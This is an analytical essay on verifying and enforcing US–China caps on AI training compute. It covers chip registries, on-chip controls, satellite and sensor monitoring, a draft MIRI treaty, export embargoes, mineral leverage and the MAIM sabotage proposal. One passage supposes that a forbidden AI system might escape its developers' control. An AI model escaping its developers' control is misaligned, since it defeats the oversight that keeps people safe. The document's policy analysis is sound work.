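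Their prediction is mainly about controls on military AI. Under a cap on training runs, inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military, because the cap would apply to civilian runs too. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned motor vehicles. Spies could then have easily spotted a secret tank force, but the civilian economy would have lost its lorries. Similarly, a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid much ordinary commercial development, while a cap above today's largest runs would affect businesses little at first. Under either cap, inspectors would have to tell training from other computing.

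### The case that Beijing would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes a more hostile argument. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that regards AI as an industrial competition, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They published the paper in July 2026 and again, lightly expanded, in the institute's journal. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle section, which they edited.

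They argue that an inspector could not see whether a model was writing a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and that computing hours, trained models and engineers cannot be inspected or capped. They also claim that Beijing wants an agreement because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to the terms while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them, and any delay would help China catch up. They cite Soviet violations and Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about and did not punish. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking technology, cloud access and skilled people.

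Trachtenberg (2025), also writing for the institute, argues more broadly in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because both want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it.

The claim about cheating is partly persuasive. An American company that broke a cap would risk lawsuits, leaks and congressional hearings, while a Chinese company acting on secret instructions would risk much less. The Soviet biological programme shows how long such a violation can last. But the paper offers little direct evidence of what Beijing intends, and its account of the Soviet record is one-sided. The Soviet Union also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors present, and took down the Krasnoyarsk radar. Cold War negotiators designed the INF and START inspections on the assumption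 that Moscow might not be honest.

Dodge and Hochberg's denial policy also undercuts their claim that compute cannot be monitored. They want controls on cloud access and on chips already sold, which officials can enforce only if they know where the chips are and who is using them. Koopmanschap and Barten directly disagree with the claim and think tracking new chips is feasible today. Brundage and Werner's point about shared interests is an answer to Trachtenberg, and the agreements with Moscow support it.

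The denial policy also depends on the two blocs staying partly connected. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key stages of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect the longer figure only if allies cooperate on strict controls. A supporter could answer that a decade is long enough to build a decisive lead, but if Beijing believed that, it would have a strong reason to finish its own supply chain sooner.

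## Checking compliance when each side makes its own chips

If China had a complete chip supply chain of its own, the US government would lose its records of what China buys. The Chinese government would lose less, because it has never had comparable information about American purchases.

### What a shared supply chain reveals

Sales records are the simplest source of evidence. Nvidia, the firms that build its chips into servers, and their distributors know who bought how many chips. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors compare several years of these records with the data centres that each country declares, and they list Huawei among the chipmakers that would have to supply records. The Chinese government has authority over Huawei, so Huawei's records would be less credible than Nvidia's records of its sales to China.

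Production figures can be used to check reported sales. If a chip designer understated its output, its figures would not match those of the companies that made the memory. Hiding chips would therefore require companies in several countries to falsify their records. But if SMIC made the processors and another Chinese company made the memory, Beijing could arrange for all the figures to agree.

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. A registry does not need shared suppliers, but someone has to enter every new chip. If a foreign company makes the chips, the buyer's government cannot easily keep some of them off the list.

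*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can send replies from another place, so the check depends on the chip's protection against tampering.

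Other controls inside a chip could reveal what it is computing. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with system software its maker has not approved. Confidential computing lets an approved program analyse data without exposing them to anyone else. Together, these features could make a chip produce a signed record of every job it runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) regard this as the most revealing kind of check, because it reads the chip's work directly. But the check is useful only to an inspector who trusts the chip's maker.

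| Source of information | Who could use it in 2026 | With two complete supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Washington, for American chips that reach Chinese users | Chinese sellers' records, if Beijing releases them |
| Processor and memory output | Washington, through its own companies and its allies' | None for Chinese chips without inspectors in Chinese factories |
| Chip registry | Neither side, until both agree to one | Still possible, but each side would enter its own chips |
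| Location checks and other built-in controls | Washington at most, on American chips abroad | Useful only if each side trusts the other's chips |

### How exact a count must be

Suppose the two governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. A cheater wants to finish one such run in 100 days. Its chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, but reach only 40 per cent of that in practice. Each chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in total, so the run takes about 29,000 chips.

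IDC's figures imply that Chinese data centres received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. The forbidden run would use 1.5 per cent of them, so an inspector who relied only on counting chips would need a total with an error below 1.5 per cent.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the average chip were half as fast as an H100, the run would take 58,000 chips, or 2.9 per cent. A run of 200 days takes half as many chips as one of 100 days, and a government that set chips aside over two years would need only about 0.4 per cent of shipments at the 2026 rate. The cap matters most, and four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

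| Cap on a training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of half a year's shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.015% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.15% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 1.5% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 14.5% |

Published estimates of China's compute are far too imprecise for checking compliance. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 45 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. With more work, researchers could probably trace much of the remainder, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to be unaccounted for.

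Factory figures have errors too. An inspector who knows how many chips a factory printed still has to estimate its yield, the share that work. If a factory printed 5 million chips and the inspector could not tell a 40 per cent yield from a 42 per cent one, the number of working chips would be uncertain by 100,000, enough for three forbidden runs. Counting finished chips avoids this uncertainty.

Random samples are more useful than totals. If inspectors had a complete list of the 2 million serial numbers and asked to see 200 of the chips, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing 1.5 per cent. If only 290 chips were missing, the number needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to see about 20,000 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling, with inspectors following chips from the factory to their destruction. But it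 fails if the list is incomplete, because inspectors will not ask to see chips that aren't on it. With separate supply chains, the government under inspection would control the list unless foreign inspectors watched its factories.

### Declarations and inspectors

Most proposals start with each side declaring what it has. Baker and colleagues would have companies declare which large chip clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to check whether the declared work is genuine and allowed, and whether anything is missing from the declarations. A cheater will choose whichever check is easiest to defeat.

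Governments could exchange lists of their data centres as soon as they agreed to, since such lists are not very intrusive. Washington and Moscow gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. A record of what the chips have computed is far more sensitive because it would include model weights, training data and code, so it would have to wait until there are secure ways of checking it.

Inspectors would count new chips at the factories and track them to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production of processors and memory, as well as packaging, testing and assembly. They think inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for leading AI chips infeasible for now, because the plants are so large and complex. That should also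 be true of China's plants, so inspectors would know which ones to monitor.

Factory inspection needs little new technology, but it is highly intrusive because a chip plant's methods are valuable secrets. Inspectors could stay at the gate, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant, but gate checks would be harder for chips than for missiles because one box can hold many chips and their function is not visible from outside.

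Inspectors in data centres would count chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors had access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and uses over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues would also copy the agency's practice of checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Counting chips exposes less than inspecting the computing itself.

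### Satellites and electricity

Inspectors can look for undeclared data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Satellites need nobody's permission and are already in use. Aircraft give a closer view but need access to the country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of its power companies.

Whether these methods work depends on the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, yet its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers would look out of place. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data showing that 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

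There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt limit. It comes mainly from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one near the upper end would be difficult.

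The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 29 megawatts, so satellites should detect them if they were all in one place. Thirty sites with about 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find. The estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use put the number of data centres of at least that size between 1,300 and 30,000 worldwide. Splitting a training run across distant sites slows it down, because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart still treat this kind of training as a serious threat to verification.

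Electricity use is also an ambiguous sign of a data centre. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

If inspectors track every new chip, they need to find hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach those sites. If one side's factories can release chips unseen, inspectors have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten already expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

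### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell training from ordinary use of existing models. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. In training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions mostly receives and returns text. A group of, say, 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to everything outside. The owner would not have to show anyone its code, but could no longer train large models there. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment.

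The restriction works far better for a high cap than for a low one. Under the earlier example's assumptions, 128 chips would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that analysts can compare it with the declared work. The tap reads the facility's most sensitive information, so Baker and colleagues would run the analysis on secured machines that release little more than whether the data match the declaration. The data must be unencrypted, or the owner must share the key. The strongest taps would also require new hardware around the chips, because makers often build the connections into the same package as the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one related device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker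 and colleagues still listed the design of suitable taps as an open problem.

Sensors that record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals are less intrusive, because they do not read the data. Analysts would estimate how much computing a data centre did and check whether its declared work accounts for all of it. The estimate is imprecise. An error of 5 per cent across 2 million chips could leave the work of 100,000 chips unexplained, enough for more than three of the forbidden runs in the example. Greater accuracy might take millions of sensors, one per chip. Baker and colleagues say the methods for interpreting the readings are also incomplete.

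Inspectors can test a developer's declarations by re-running parts of its training. The developer saves copies of its model during training and records the data and code it used. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random and repeat the calculations from the saved copy at the start of each. If the result does not approximately match the next saved copy, the record is suspect. This requires a computing cluster that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side would control what information leaves the building. Nobody has yet shown that the method can catch a government that designs false records to pass it.

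Separate supply chains make it harder to check a company's training by repeating it. If a Chinese company trains on Nvidia chips, American inspectors can repeat its work on the same model of chip from a supplier they trust. Repeating DeepSeek's planned V5 run on other Ascend chips would mean relying on Huawei, which might have hidden a function in them that makes false results look correct. Simulating the chip in software would avoid this risk, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times. They mainly suggest that the developer convert its code to run on the inspectors' own chips, where the results should roughly match.

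### Asking the people involved

Some checks depend on people instead of equipment, such as interviewing engineers, rewarding whistleblowers and spying. Interviews and whistleblower schemes are relatively cheap and need no new technology, so governments could use them early. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and many more people build and maintain the data centres. A project involving so many people is hard to keep secret. But a government could assign a small, closely watched team, and may need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. Speaking to a foreign inspector would also be much riskier for an engineer in China than for one in California, so Beijing would probably learn more from interviews than Washington would.

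### A treaty built on these checks

The most detailed plan for combining these methods is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI, if built with today's methods, to cause human extinction. The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day.

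Training runs between 10²² FLOP and the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would face no controls. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, since many of those models are public and no treaty could recall them.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register the chips, and would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had witnessed its destruction, so a government couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

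Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two powers would also have to agree before anyone sold chipmaking machines to another country, and they could limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. These terms would apply to factories in both blocs. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

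Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Inspectors would need about two years to find the rest, while the two rivals in the earlier bargaining illustration had only seven quarters to catch cheating.

The low cap is the treaty's greatest difficulty, because 290 chips could reach it in 100 days and satellites would not find them. Baker and colleagues designed their six kinds of check for thousands of chips working for several months, so they do not claim to cover a run this small. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very hard to locate.

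A higher cap would be easier to check at first, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in three years. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and that research is harder to inspect than a data centre.

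If one side suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having each power run its own verification programme, with access to everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious, although it would not show what was inside the building.

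### Would inspectors trust the other side's chips anyway?

One reply to the worry about separate supply chains is that a shared one helps less with checking compliance than it seems to, because neither government would believe evidence from its rival's chips. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a signed record from an Nvidia chip in Texas, even if Nvidia also supplied China's data centres.

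The reply is largely right about controls inside the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with these controls, especially between the United States and China. Even if the maker is trustworthy, the side under inspection has the chip and can attack it for months. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Beijing would therefore lose nothing, while Washington would lose a tool that probably could not stop a determined state.

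That tool is still useful against smugglers and companies, which have fewer resources than a government. Scher and colleagues think location tracking through software updates would work mainly against these groups. If Beijing signed an agreement and meant to keep it, its officials would have to find smugglers and companies that broke it. Chinese chips with similar controls could help them do that, even if American inspectors did not trust the chips.

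Inspectors can compare sales records and factory output from companies in several countries without relying on what a rival's chips report. Separate compute blocs would remove this evidence for Chinese chips, and inspectors in Chinese factories could replace it only with Beijing's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten find that governments could track new chips, but they assume that each country enforces the rules at home and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

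Separation affects the external methods less, because inspectors can bring their own equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple, public sensor design, supervise how the sensors are made and take apart a random sample. The sensors do not need the most advanced chips, so either bloc could probably produce them. But they can monitor only the data centres that inspectors know about.

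How much separation matters therefore depends on the cap. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290,000 chips in 100 days, and a government would struggle to hide that many from satellites even if it made them all itself. At 10²⁴, a few hundred smuggled or unlisted chips would be enough, and inspectors could miss them even with a fully shared supply chain. Separation does the most harm between these levels. There, a cheater can split a run among sites too small for satellites to identify, but still needs thousands of chips, which a complete record of production would reveal.

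## Punishing violations with and without a shared chokepoint

A government that finds a forbidden training run still has to punish the violator, and the most direct way is to stop selling it chips.

### How a chokepoint becomes a penalty

Companies that trade across borders tend to use whichever supplier or exchange already has the most customers, so a few hubs end up handling most of the business. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use these hubs against one another. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes what such a government gains as a bargaining advantage.

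A government can do little with authority over a hub unless a law lets it use that authority. One of Farrell and Newman's examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012, after the European Union forbade it to serve them. By contrast, US intelligence agencies could read much of the world's internet traffic because it passed through American companies and cables, but no American law let the government order those companies to cut other countries off.

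The United States has the legal authority over chips that it lacked over the internet, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can forbid a sale. But it shares control of the chip supply chain's hubs with partners in Europe and Asia, and Farrell and Newman expect states in that position to need one another's cooperation.

In 2018 the United States used a chokepoint to enforce a promise. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, had admitted breaking American sanctions and had promised the Commerce Department that it would discipline the staff responsible. In April, after finding that ZTE had not done so, the department barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board. But Farrell and Newman think the episode also led the Chinese government to reconsider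 its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a close coalition must hold nearly the whole market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and a cut-off must hurt them far more than it hurts the seller. Chinese medical masks failed the second test in 2020. The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China when the pandemic began, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

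Nvidia dominates the AI chip market worldwide, with a share of more than 85 per cent according to Fishman. It no longer dominates in China, where the chokepoint remains only because domestic factories cannot yet meet demand.

### How fast a cut-off bites

Chips last for years, so an embargo leaves the violator with every chip it already has. Suppose a bloc's compute doubles every year and imports supply all the growth. If the imports stop, the bloc keeps its installed stock, which is half of what it expected to have after one year and a quarter after two. The shortfall is smaller if the bloc's own factories supply part of the growth and carry on as planned. Let m be the share of growth that came from imports. After t years, the bloc has this fraction of the compute it expected:

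1 − m(1 − 2^−t)

| Share of growth from imports | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 56% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 81% | 78% |

A bloc that makes half of its own new chips never falls below half of its plan, however long the embargo lasts.

An embargo would also come too late to stop the run that provoked it. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example takes 29,000 chips for 100 days, and China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if all of China's growth in compute had come from imports, it would have only 17 per cent less compute than planned when the run finished.

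In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where he then worked, Barath Harithas considered how a Chinese planner might respond to a long embargo. The planner would pool the country's chips so that at least one laboratory could keep up, and would pay for research into algorithms that need less compute. The planner would also hide large clusters near aluminium smelters or hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use looks normal. Harithas thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He expected pooling to fail once training a leading model took millions of chips.

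An embargo is therefore better at keeping a rival away from the frontier over several years than at enforcing a cap. A bloc with a fixed stock of compute falls behind as the frontier advances. But because the cap stays fixed while better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train forbidden systems, a violator's existing stock becomes more useful for cheating each year.

Rented compute is the exception, because the owner of the chips can withdraw it the same day. Cloud companies already meter customers' use for billing and can revoke access in real time, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. A bloc that rents a quarter of its compute from its rival loses that quarter as soon as the rival cuts it off. If it also imported all its growth, after a year it would have 37.5 per cent of the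 compute it had planned, instead of the 50 per cent it would have had without renting.

A lasting penalty gives inspectors more time to catch cheating, but self-sufficiency removes some of that time. In the earlier bargaining illustration, two rivals had to catch cheating within 7 quarters, because a cheater gained 2 per quarter until discovery and lost only 0.5 per quarter afterwards. If an embargo made the cheater lose a further 1 per quarter permanently, the deadline would be 18 quarters. If the cheater could replace the lost supplies after three years, it would be 11.

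Koopmanschap and Barten would use concentrated supply mainly to prevent violations. Governments would halt factories that inspectors could not track and, by default, refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines to unmonitored places. Inspectors could switch off chips whose work they could not verify and, as a last resort, shut down the whole data centre. A shutdown is simple once all the chips are in monitored buildings, because each building's operator can cut the power from a single point. The paper treats penalties for governments as out of scope.

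Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and four include kill switches, which disable chips remotely. With two complete supply chains, Washington could not pressure China by withholding chips, and Beijing would not accept a kill switch that Americans controlled. Only Beijing could order SMIC to stop production or cut the power to a Chinese data centre, so enforcement would rest with the government that the agreement is meant to restrain.

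### China's leverage is in minerals

The United States and its allies control the chip chokepoint, so only they can use it to punish violations. If an American company broke a training cap, Beijing would have no chips to withhold from it. This matters to Beijing in deciding whether to sign, because a treaty that relied on chip embargoes could punish only China.

China has a similar chokepoint in critical minerals, especially rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in car motors and weapons. It refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. When President Trump raised tariffs in spring 2025, Beijing cut exports of rare-earth magnets, and Ford had to close its Chicago plant in May, according to Evli, a Finnish fund manager. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, which all but ended trade between the two countries until they agreed to a truce.

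Withholding magnets does harm sooner than withholding chips because factories use magnets up. A carmaker with a month's stock has to stop after a month, while a data centre that gets no new chips keeps running. Withholding magnets also costs the seller little. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that a 30 per cent disruption to America's supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. That seems high for one metal, but even a tenth of it would be many times what China would lose in sales.

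A mineral embargo would mostly hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers, so it would not stop an American laboratory from finishing a forbidden model. Beijing would have to hope that the injured industries put pressure on the White House, as they seem to have done in 2025. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman treat the framework deal that Washington announced with China that June as the moment when the United States learned what it was like to be the target of its own methods of economic coercion.

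This leverage will fade too. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks America can break China's hold on the supply chain in two years. In early 2026 Vice-President Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to work on the problem. While both chokepoints last, each government has something to lose by cheating. Whichever country first replaces the other's supply, China by making its own advanced chips or the United States by finding other sources of minerals, will be the only one with a supply to withhold.

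### What four years of chip pressure produced

Washington's export controls since October 2022 offer some evidence on whether one-sided leverage drives self-reliance, but they are a poor test of whether it produces agreements, because Washington attached no demands to them. Jake Sullivan said their purpose was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Fishman calls this attrition, as distinct from coercion, which aims to change another government's behavior. China could not have earned relief by accepting limits on AI, so we can learn little about what a conditional threat would achieve from the fact that it accepted none under this pressure.

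The evidence on self-reliance is better, but analysts disagree about the cause. A 2026 commentary from the Asia Society argues that the controls did not create China's ambition to be self-sufficient in chips, which Beijing has pursued since 2014, wasting billions of dollars. It estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with only about a third of the yield. On this view, the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware at a critical time, as intended.

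The commentary is right about the government, but Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips for years after 2014. Nvidia lost most of its Chinese market only after Washington's controls began. Beijing had wanted domestic chips all along, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy them.

Washington then tried the opposite policy, but offering more chips did not restore China's dependence once Beijing had decided it was dangerous. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing change would let Chinese buyers have almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were due to make that year. Beijing approved imports selectively and reportedly required some buyers to purchase domestic chips too, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran expected such imports to be a stopgap while Chinese production grew. Most of the H200s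 that reached Hong Kong were still waiting there in November, which suggests that even this expectation was optimistic.

Other sanctions have had similar effects. After Washington blocked Russian companies from parts of the American financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but Fishman thinks it could support trade in China's currency on a meaningful scale if Washington cut China off from the dollar.

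Chip pressure therefore produced no recorded limit on AI from 2022 to 2026. The quickest bargain came in 2025, when each side could hurt the other within weeks, and it covered tariffs and supplies.

### Deny, sell or trade

Supporters of denial want to keep China short of compute and negotiate, if at all, from a strong lead. They can point to real shortages, such as when Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, had to limit daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their previous level after demand overwhelmed its servers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips can remain a chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers such as DeepSeek get more from less hardware. Chatham House also complains that Washington's frequent policy changes make planning difficult for allies in the supply chain. It would add controls on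 who may use advanced models and on what scale.

Denying a country chips is also hard to combine with enforcing a treaty, because a government cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. Fishman argues that if Washington wants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, it should let China depend on American technology and keep the cut-off in reserve, but if it wants to weaken China in case of war, it should cut off the technology now. A treaty penalty is meant to deter, so it requires letting the other country stay dependent.

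Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended chip sales as a way to get China "addicted" to American chips. Sales would give Washington future shipments to withhold, but it could not take back chips already sold. A million H200s would increase China's end-of-2025 compute by about half. According to the Asia Society commentary, such sales also free Huawei's scarce chips for export.

A third policy would trade access to compute for safety commitments. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, calls this a strategy of leverage and counts promoters of international AI safety standards among its supporters. He mainly had the Gulf states and other uncommitted countries in mind. For China, the strategy might mean licences for rented compute that lapse if Beijing blocks an inspection. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals, so Washington would not need a new system.

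Of these policies, trading access suits enforcement best, because a cloud company can withdraw rented compute immediately and keeps the chips. Beijing would have to believe that supply would continue while it complied, but Washington has reversed its chip policy several times since January 2025. Tang and Tran also warn that each new condition gives China another reason to build its own compute, which shortens how long the conditions have any force. The offer would be worth most now, while Chinese companies still want foreign compute and Chinese factories cannot meet demand.

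### Suspension and trade penalties between independent blocs

If neither bloc needed the other's chips and one violated an agreement, the other's simplest response would be to stop complying too. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a serious breach of a two-party treaty. This response doesn't require allies or shared suppliers, but its force depends on how quickly the injured side can catch up.

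Suppose one government starts a forbidden run that will take 100 days. The other discovers it on day 60 and needs a week to start a run of its own. If the two have equal compute, the second run ends on day 167, 67 days after the first. If the second government has seven times as much compute, devotes the same share of it to the run, and the work speeds up in proportion, its run takes about 14 days and ends around day 81, before the first.

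With compute as unequal as it was at the end of 2025, the United States could answer a Chinese breakout in time, but China could not answer an American one. An American run of 14 days might be over before anyone in Beijing noticed it. If the blocs had equal compute, each would have a credible threat, but only if it discovered violations early. A government that learned of the run only when it ended would be 107 days behind.

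Suspension also works better for some dangers than others. If each side mainly fears that the other will get ahead, the threat to resume training is believable. It is less believable if both think the forbidden system might escape its developers' control. Building a second one in response would then endanger the country that built it, which is the same difficulty that Oye's twenty prisoners had.

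Two blocs with separate compute could still penalise each other through trade and finance. Tariffs are a weak penalty, because the United States takes only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, and in 2025 China's total exports reached a record even though its sales to America fell sharply. Financial sanctions are stronger, because traders use the dollar in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions.

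Punishing a violation also hurts the punisher, which limits punishment with or without a shared chokepoint. Suppose that, in the bargaining illustration, each rival loses 2 per quarter in a trade war. Each counts half of the other's loss as a gain, so the cheater is worse off by 1, which extends the deadline for detection from 7 quarters to 18. But the punisher is also worse off by 1, so it has the same reason to settle. The truce of 2025 suggests that governments do settle, and a cheater that expected this would take the threat less seriously.

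Trade penalties also need evidence that others will accept. A government can suspend its own compliance based on secret intelligence, but to keep up sanctions for years, it has to persuade allies, companies and voters that the violation happened, and it may be unwilling to reveal how it knows. In a fully divided system, it would have no sales records to publish and would have to rely on inspectors' findings or its spies.

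### Threatening to sabotage the other side's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a penalty that requires no trade. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, and they want governments to make it more predictable by agreeing on a sequence of escalating steps.

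Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the proposal's critics. They say the activity most worth deterring is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They also think sabotage would work, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and most laboratories have weak security.

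Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the views of critics who doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting its project under threat as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This answers only part of the objection. Sabotage takes away the cheater's gain but adds little further loss, so it deters only if it is very likely to succeed.

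David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if it proved faster. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that made nuclear deterrence work, and that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage happens before the dangerous system exists, so it does not depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it could identify the attacker.

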